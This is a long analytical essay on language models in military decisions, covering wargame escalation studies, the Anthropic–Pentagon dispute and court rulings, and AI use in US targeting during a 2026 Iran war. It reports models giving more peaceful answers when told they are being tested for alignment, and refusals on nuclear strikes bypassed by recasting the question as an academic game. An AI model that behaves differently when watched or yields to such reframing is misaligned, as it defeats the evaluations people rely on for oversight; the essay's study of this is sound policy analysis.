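However, the game rewarded escalation. A player gained territory if its action was more severe than its opponent's, and the larger the gap, the more it gained. A large enough gain won the game. The instructions added to the pressure. For instance, one side read that its opportunity might not come again. So it isn't very surprising that capable players escalated. The experiment shows that the models would threaten or use nuclear weapons to win, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if they weren't trying to win a game.

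Repetition probably explains part of the gap between Payne's results and the benchmark. In 95% of his games at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, while nuclear use made up less than 2% of the benchmark's answers. An average game had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear, roughly half of such games would include a nuclear strike. The rest of the gap presumably comes from counting threats, from how the game rewarded escalation and from how each side reacted to the other.

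### Whether models know it is a test

Critics can reasonably object that a model may treat these simulations as fiction. Its training data probably includes many war stories and strategy games, and it may just be continuing a similar story. If so, its behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence of what it would do with a real launcher.

Rivera and colleagues tested one version of this objection. In their normal prompt, they told the models that their actions would have real consequences. When they instead told the models that the scenario was purely a simulation, average escalation scores did not change significantly. This is some evidence against the objection, at least for 2023 models.

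Later experiments suggest that the framing matters, but not in the way the objection assumes. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths, and economic cost across 32 scenarios. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the normal prompt and ten times with a sentence added to tell it that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

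That sentence reduced the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing to go to war. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models with the normal prompt, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 of them when the sentence was added. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The change in the weight they gave to civilian deaths was too small to distinguish from zero.

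Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive, and his normal prompt was also fairly artificial. But if a model becomes more peaceful when it notices a safety test, an obvious test will underestimate how willing it is to use force elsewhere.

An academic setting can make models more willing to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a fixed history of nine rounds of rising tension and asked them only for the tenth and last move. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

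A refusal in ordinary conversation doesn't mean the model will refuse in a different setting. A researcher needs a simulated game to get any answer at all, but a military customer could use the same method to get a strike plan. It seems unsafe to rely on a model's reluctance as a barrier between the fourth and fifth rungs.

### Other objections

Other details of the prompt also change the results. Jensen and colleagues found that adding two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was at risk and one raising a strategic nuclear strike, increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points but had no significant effect on five of the eight models. The country being advised mattered more. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect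 the countries' actual policies, and many answers about China did mention its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues also report Touchent's finding that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

This is a good reason not to quote any single percentage as the rate at which models use nuclear weapons, but it isn't reassuring. An adviser whose answer depends on wording is unreliable even if its average answer is moderate. In a war, the prompts would come from hurried staff officers and from other software, and nobody would have tested most of the wordings.

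Human players also escalate, so a fair comparison would judge the models against real officers. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier wargames in which people tended to be more cautious than the models in their study, but those people played different games. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, partly because experts can disagree so sharply that a useful comparison would need a great many of them. The long absence of nuclear war doesn't settle the question either, because, as Payne points out, the world has only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons and may have been partly lucky.

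*Human vs. Machine* remains the most useful evidence here because people and models played the same game. It supports only the claim that models behave differently from experts, but that difference is still a problem for commanders. They know from long experience how people fail under pressure and have built procedures around those failures. They have no comparable experience with a model that acts sensibly in four runs and threatens a nuclear strike in the fifth.

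The last common objection is that the scenario is imaginary. No armed force has said that it would let a chatbot launch nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) also opposes letting them do so. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons.

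Researchers usually reply that models will influence those decisions without making them, by writing the assessments and options that leaders see. Rivera and colleagues also expect officials to rely on the models more and more, through automation bias. That reply is convincing for the third and fourth rungs, but it changes what the experiments need to test. A game in which models control whole countries by themselves measures the wrong thing if the concern is a tired officer reading a list of options that a model wrote. None of these experiments tested whether a real officer would notice a bad proposal from a model.

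The objection is also less reassuring about conventional weapons, because software that identifies targets such as trucks may be connected to a launcher long before any model has a role in nuclear command.

### What a developer's risk report can tell an armed force

Developers' published risk assessments offer another way to judge a model besides games. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Of the thresholds in Anthropic's framework, the one for models in high-stakes settings comes closest to the weapons criterion.

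An armed force can't simply apply a developer's assessment of a model to a system it has since armed. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, connecting it to a missile battery removes part of the reason for thinking it safe, even if the model is no more intelligent than before.

Somebody would therefore have to assess the model again for military use, and it isn't clear that anyone could. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no existing method can verify whether an advanced model in military use will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It adds that this would undermine an arms control agreement between two countries that use models to help with their decisions, because neither could be sure what the other's model would do.

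### Simulations and the upper rungs

Simulations can show that a model is capable of a particular failure. These experiments have made it hard to argue that safety training would stop a commercial model from choosing a nuclear strike, or that an agent would always obey a superior's refusal. That is enough to justify withholding a model from the fifth rung until somebody explains why the failure wouldn't happen there.

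Wargames are much worse at showing that a model is safe than at exposing its failures. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that they are useful as stress tests but can't by themselves make the case that a system is safe enough for consequential use. Matlin would therefore not let any wargame run with language models inform military plans or policy without a safety case that others could audit. Another worry is that a model often plays the referee as well as the players, so it can decide both what a country attempts and what happens as a result, as in the 2024 wargame, where GPT-3.5 described the consequences of every move.

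It is also unclear why the models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggest that writers on international relations pay more attention to how conflicts escalate than to how they calm down, and that models may have learned this from them. The rules of a game can also encourage escalation, as Payne's did. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players with a border dispute and concluded that nobody yet knows the source. The source matters for the fifth rung because a real system with different instructions might be calmer if the game's rules are to blame, whereas a tendency that comes from training could carry over to any system that uses the model.

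Most of the experiments also test strategic decisions, such as whether a country should threaten, invade or launch, rather than the decisions involved in operating an ordinary weapon. Software that controls a launcher has to determine whether the vehicle in an image is a missile carrier or a grain lorry, and whether anyone is standing next to it. A model could show restraint in a diplomatic crisis and still get this wrong. Anthropic refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the model wasn't reliable enough, and a wargame about nuclear strategy can't confirm or refute that.

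*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closer to the decisions on the ladder. It put three models through 30 conflict simulations each and measured how often they chose civilian targets. It argues that the debate about weapons beyond human control has drawn attention away from language models already entering military systems for deciding on the use of force. However, the models in these simulations choose from targets that somebody has already described in words. The earlier step of identifying a launcher in a camera image needs a different test, with real sensors, bad weather and an enemy who is trying to hide.

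A developer can't easily run that test. As Jensen and colleagues note, a model in use, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the basic version that researchers examine, so someone has to test the finished system separately. For a weapon, that system usually belongs to the armed force.

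## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, 2025 to 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had to decide how far to trust the military with finished weapons that the military could test but the company couldn't. It refused to permit two uses, one of which was autonomous killing. The department then declared the company a risk to national security, and two courts have since reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

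The fullest public account of the dispute is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin set out the facts, most of which were undisputed, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

### From the July 2025 agreement to the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

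Anthropic gave the department a looser usage policy than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lin found that the Pentagon had not previously treated these restrictions as a security risk.

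The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to the whole industry. In his AI strategy for the department, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The relevant subsection included the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

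The word "lawful" permits a great deal when applied to weapons, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons subject to a senior review. If Anthropic had accepted the new term, that review would have been the main obstacle to Claude reaching the fifth rung of the ladder. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Lin describes their private talks as respectful throughout, but the two sides were less restrained in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

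Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

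Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. That designation is a government finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier from them. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

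Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably, and that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose that second ban.

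The formal designations are dated 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here." In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had to sue in two courts because Hegseth relied on two separate statutes.

### A limit without an off switch

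The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users agree to a usage policy. The safeguards are much weaker on Claude Gov. They record a risk score for each prompt, but they can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Anthropic can't see the prompts either. It supplies a model to the department or one of its main contractors, and the department and outside cloud companies test it before approving it for use. After that the model does not change. Anthropic can't shut it down or patch it like ordinary software. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests and approves before replacing the old one.

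The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was therefore "a purely contractual limit", in Lin's words. If an officer had connected Claude to a launcher and let it fire at the truck by the wood without asking anyone, Anthropic would have found out from a journalist or a whistleblower, or perhaps not at all. It could then have gone to court or refused to supply the next version, but it could not have stopped the launcher. Willingness to act is one of the five conditions for a working tripwire, and the one that developers are usually thought to lack. Anthropic met that condition, but it had no reliable way to notice a breach and no technical power to respond to one.

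A contractual limit can still have some effect. A contractor's engineer asked to connect Claude to a launcher can cite the contract and refuse, and government lawyers may advise against a clear breach. The Pentagon tried hard to remove the two restrictions, which suggests that it expected them to bind it.

Anthropic's restriction was also narrower than Schmidt's criterion. "Lethal autonomous warfare" would not obviously cover a gun that shoots down uncrewed drones, although the AI would have direct access to a weapon. Anthropic did not object to offensive cyber operations either. The company evidently cared most about machines killing people without human control.

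### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic's main argument against arming Claude was that the model was not reliable enough. Amodei told Michael that, judging by its training and testing, Claude could not yet be trusted to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its understanding of how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

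This is a good reason for a supplier to refuse a particular use. A company that knows its engine sometimes stalls in extreme cold can decline to sell it for Arctic rescue aircraft without claiming to know more about rescue than the pilots do. The wargame experiments support Anthropic only indirectly, since they did not test whether a model can recognise a target in an image.

But if a later Claude identified targets more accurately than soldiers do, Anthropic could no longer refuse on the grounds of unreliability and would need a different reason. The Pentagon could also answer that it would test any weapon before fielding it, so it should judge whether the weapon works. Anthropic's best reply is probably that the Pentagon's tests may miss failures that Anthropic, as the developer, knows how to look for.

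The company's second reason does not depend on how well Claude performs. It told the court that giving up the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values". It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If the law is out of date, a promise to act lawfully offers less protection than it appears to. The same is true for weapons, because the Pentagon itself writes the main US rule on autonomy in weapons.

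Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong choice, which makes it hard to believe that he wanted to coerce the armed forces.

### Why the Pentagon objected

The department's best argument is that decisions about military operations should rest with the president and the defence secretary, who answer to voters and Congress, rather than with the executives of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. One supplier's restrictions might be manageable, but an armed force buys software from hundreds of companies. If each reserved the right to rule out lawful operations it disliked, commanders would have to plan around every company's rules.

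Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a more moderate version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He agrees that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to the operational uncertainty that follows when the military depends on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

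Michael also warned, in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought somebody had crossed one of its red lines. He feared that soldiers who relied on the model would then lose it when they needed it most. The memorandum is the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed.

Michael pointed to two incidents. One was a meeting on 4 December at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He described this as an "approval role" in military decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy, and she is right that offering exceptions makes a ban less strict. But a commander with missiles approaching can't wait for someone at a company to answer the phone,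 so an exception that only the supplier can grant works like a veto in an emergency.

In the second incident, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to news stories in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. But he identified no action by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it. If a supplier can't ask how the military used its product, it is even less likely to notice a breach of its limits.

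The one real case of Claude refusing government work came in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the model rejected some of its prompts. This happened because the agency was using the wrong version, the ordinary commercial one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon feared roughly this kind of failure, but this case had nothing to do with the contract.

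Michael feared a sudden shutdown, but Anthropic had no off switch. By the summer, the government no longer argued before Lin that the company could interfere with a model already in use. In a filing in the other case, quoted by Law & Crime, Anthropic complained that Hegseth "falls back to a different justification". This was that the company might secretly build limits into a future model before delivering it, and that the department's tests might miss them.

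This later argument is harder to dismiss. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully inspect the result. Models can also change their answers when told they are being tested, as the experiment on willingness to start wars showed, so a customer can't be sure that its tests will reveal everything. However, this is a reason to worry about every supplier of AI models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. It said Anthropic differed from other suppliers because the department no longer trusted it.

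### The California judgment

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and let it switch to other suppliers by ordinary legal means. She held a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment, meaning that she saw no factual dispute that needed a trial.

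Her first main conclusion was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

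The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin found this unconvincing, partly because the government had also told her that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of what the contract said. On that theory, Anthropic would still have been a risk if it had accepted every term on 27 February, so its refusal to sign could not fully explain the government's judgment.

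She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as referring to covert acts, which are quite different from a company openly insisting on a contract term and telling newspapers why.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to determine that less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available and explain to Congress which ones he had considered. Lin found only standard phrases to that effect. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. The company also had no warning and no chance to respond, which violated its Fifth Amendment right to due process.

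In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and according to news reports the National Security Agency began to deploy it. Lin thought these actions were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers. The judgment also gives a supplier no right to keep its contract, which matters more to anyone who wants developers to enforce red lines. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". On this view, the government may drop a developer that refuses to arm its model, but may not brand it an enemy for publicly explaining why.

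### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). Only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under that law. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

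At the hearing in May, two of the three judges emphasized how little anyone can know about what a model will do. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, she and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from the wording of the two statutes.

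| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
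| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The panel upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the two main definitions in Katsas's majority opinion. To "manipulate" is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. Anthropic controls how Claude works and declines to allow two uses of it, so on this reading the company poses a risk of manipulating Claude to deny its use. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

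Anthropic said it had no back door and no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered for the majority that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Keeping the same version would protect the department from later changes by Anthropic, but that version would soon fall behind other models. The department will therefore want the next version, and Anthropic decides how to train it.

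The point about dependence is sound. Models improve every few months, so the power to withhold the next one is real leverage, and it may be the only leverage Anthropic had. It is less clear that retraining could cause the emergency the majority described. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. But the old version keeps working until the department replaces it. If a new version refused too much in testing, the department could keep the old one for a while or buy a competitor's. Such a shutdown would happen only if Anthropic built in a limit that every test missed and that then took effect in the middle of a battle. The majority did not need to find this likely, because it gave the department extra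 deference on questions of national security.

The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than choose a less drastic option, to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. This is one of the department's better practical points, because Claude was already in other companies' products and a clause is harder to track through dozens of contracts than to follow in one.

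The majority also rejected the free speech claim that had succeeded in California. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but held that the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential. Anthropic had refused the term and publicised its refusal within the same few weeks. Lin attributed the punishment to the publicity, while Katsas and Rao attributed it to the refusal. Hegseth's post on X, which referred to "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", seems to fit Lin's explanation better. The majority's explanation is supported by the fact that the dispute began with the contract, and that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing government work over it.

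Henderson disagreed about what the statute meant. At the hearing, Law & Crime reported, she had said she could see no evidence of maliciousness "for the life of me". In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires intentional and deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

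She also wrote that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way for the government to pressure its suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to different threats.

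Henderson's reading seems more natural. Many software licences restrict what the buyer may do, and under the majority's definitions any such restriction could count as manipulating a product to deny its use. The department must still conclude that the restriction endangers national security, but courts defer to it most on that question. The majority can answer the charge that it contradicted Lin, because it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under section 3252, whose definition is narrower.

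### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider, or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (a rehearing "en banc"). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give the advance notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier cases and the California judgment.

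The majority had treated the lack of notice as harmless, reasoning that an earlier chance to object would have made no difference. The department sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. An earlier objection may not have swayed Hegseth either, but such a rule rewards officials who decide before hearing objections.

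The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Unless a court overturns the September ruling, the designation under section 4713 remains in force, regardless of what happens to the designation that Lin set aside.

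### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement's conditions rely on keeping OpenAI's models in data centres and using classifiers to help check that people stay in control.

In a message to staff that The Information published and the government put into the court record, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". He had an interest in saying so, and he was writing on the day his company lost its largest political fight, but he had a point about enforcement. If OpenAI's classifiers can't confirm that a person reviewed an attack, and can't block an attack that the government calls lawful, they add little to what the law already requires.

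Anthropic's restriction was no easier to enforce, but the two companies had agreed to different terms. The Pentagon would have broken its contract with Anthropic if it had connected Claude to a launcher. If it used OpenAI's model to control every step before firing, it could argue that it had respected the condition about data centres, and OpenAI would have little ground for complaint as long as the action was lawful.

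Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about how people might misuse the technology. Their support is some evidence of opinion among engineers, but engineers don't decide whether their companies sign contracts with the Pentagon. Hegseth said that no other supplier had raised these concerns, which suggests that their employers were more accommodating.

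### Whether the refusal changed what the military could do

In the short run, Anthropic's refusal changed very little. Lin's statement of the facts describes no operation that the two restrictions prevented and no Pentagon request to put Claude in charge of a weapon. The department also kept the model after calling it a danger, and US forces reportedly used it in the Iran war. In April, after Lin's provisional order, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted reports that government employees and contractors were still using Claude.

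The refusal could still matter later if replacing Claude slows the Pentagon down. The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Michael had admitted that switching would not be easy. But any slowdown would affect everything Claude did, including summarising reports and translating documents. It would delay autonomous weapons only if the Pentagon had been about to use Claude in one, and nothing in Lin's account suggests that it was.

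Google lost one contract and possibly some later work by leaving Project Maven in 2018. Anthropic stood to lose much more. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100% and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked what the dispute meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Lin's rulings removed some of this pressure, but other developers considering similar restrictions will have noticed the commercial risk.

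The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also creates a problem for any developer that wants to enforce a limit on weapons. Anthropic's restriction was weak because the company had no off switch, but building one would have confirmed Michael's original fear that a supplier might disable a model during a battle. Under the September ruling, even a contract clause can be enough for exclusion. The president had gone further in June with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which is directed against suppliers' off switches.

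The exclusion may have brought AI closer to weapons. While the Pentagon relied on Claude, the model could help with intelligence and planning, but the contract ruled out its use in autonomous lethal attacks. A replacement supplied for all lawful uses could do the same work without that restriction. Anthropic kept its own model out of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon favoured substitutes from companies that would not insist on the same limit.

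## AI in US targeting during the Iran war, 2026

The US air and missile campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic expired. US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, which still contained Claude. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as one part of a much larger targeting system.

Only part of what that system did in the war is public. Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, complained that debates about AI in war lacked basic facts, such as which systems armed forces were using and whether they worked. "The government won't tell you," he said. The public record consists mostly of short official statements and anonymous accounts to reporters.

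### What the software did

Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons to attack them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, spoke more generally of "advanced AI tools". He said they sifted "vast amounts of data in seconds" and led to "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026). Fox News (2026) reported that the military also said humans make the final decisions.

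That assurance is compatible with any of the first four rungs of the ladder, because an officer makes the final call whether they approve a finished strike plan after ten seconds or study it for an hour first.

The table places the uses that officials or reporters have described on the ladder.

| Use of AI | Rung | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting aerial images, phone tracking and other intelligence | 1. Summary | How much of this work language models did |
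| Identifying priority targets | 2. Nomination | How many of the targets people had already chosen before the war |
| Helping to choose weapons | 3. Recommendation | How often officers rejected the suggestion |
| Generating strike coordinates | Part of 4. Preparation | Whether the strike then needed only an approval |
| Identifying a Chinese ship's cargo | Between 1 and 2 | Which chatbot the analyst used |
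| New autonomous weapons | 5. Release, if they fired without approval | Which weapons, and whether they did |

The fourth row comes from a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times. Maven reportedly generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, which enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets. That wording implies that some of the coordinates came from elsewhere, probably from lists people had compiled before the war.

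There is little evidence for the last row. The moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, held more than three months into the war, said that the military was using "some of its new autonomous weapons" on the battlefield, but didn't name a weapon or explain what "autonomous" meant. If any of these weapons selected its own targets, it had direct access on the strict reading. None of the accounts describes a language model releasing a weapon.

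### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Some reports put the number of dead at more than 150 and others at more than 170, most of them children. Klare notes that The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible.

The immediate cause of the strike seems to have been an old record. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an LA Times investigation, adds that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

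The military also had an optional vetting process that might have caught the mistake. A former senior intelligence official told the LA Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting. The harshest critic in the LA Times report was Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, so the criticism doesn't come only from opponents of military AI.

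Accounts differ on AI's part in the school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed people. Thousands of people gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists long before a conflict, and according to these sources, they failed to notice subtle changes. Semafor says AI would be unlikely to make this error.

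Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says there are still questions about Maven's role. He cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir responded to the strike with upgrades designed to make Maven re-review the underlying intelligence before it recommends anything. This suggests that Maven had not been reviewing the intelligence well enough, although Palantir may have added the check as a precaution even if Maven was not at fault.

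Semafor's sources are probably right that the error began with people, since the outdated record came from them. But the software could also have contributed, because a platform that adds coordinates from an old file to a strike list passes the mistake on, and faster than a person would. Nobody has established publicly whether Maven suggested the school as a target, whether a language model handled the file, or whether a person checked it. Air Force Times reported that the last question had become central to the inquiries and still had no official answer.

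### The Chinese ship

The second incident became public on 18 September 2026 in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article said that a false report had circulated across the US military that spring, claiming a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's sources' account of the mistake. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

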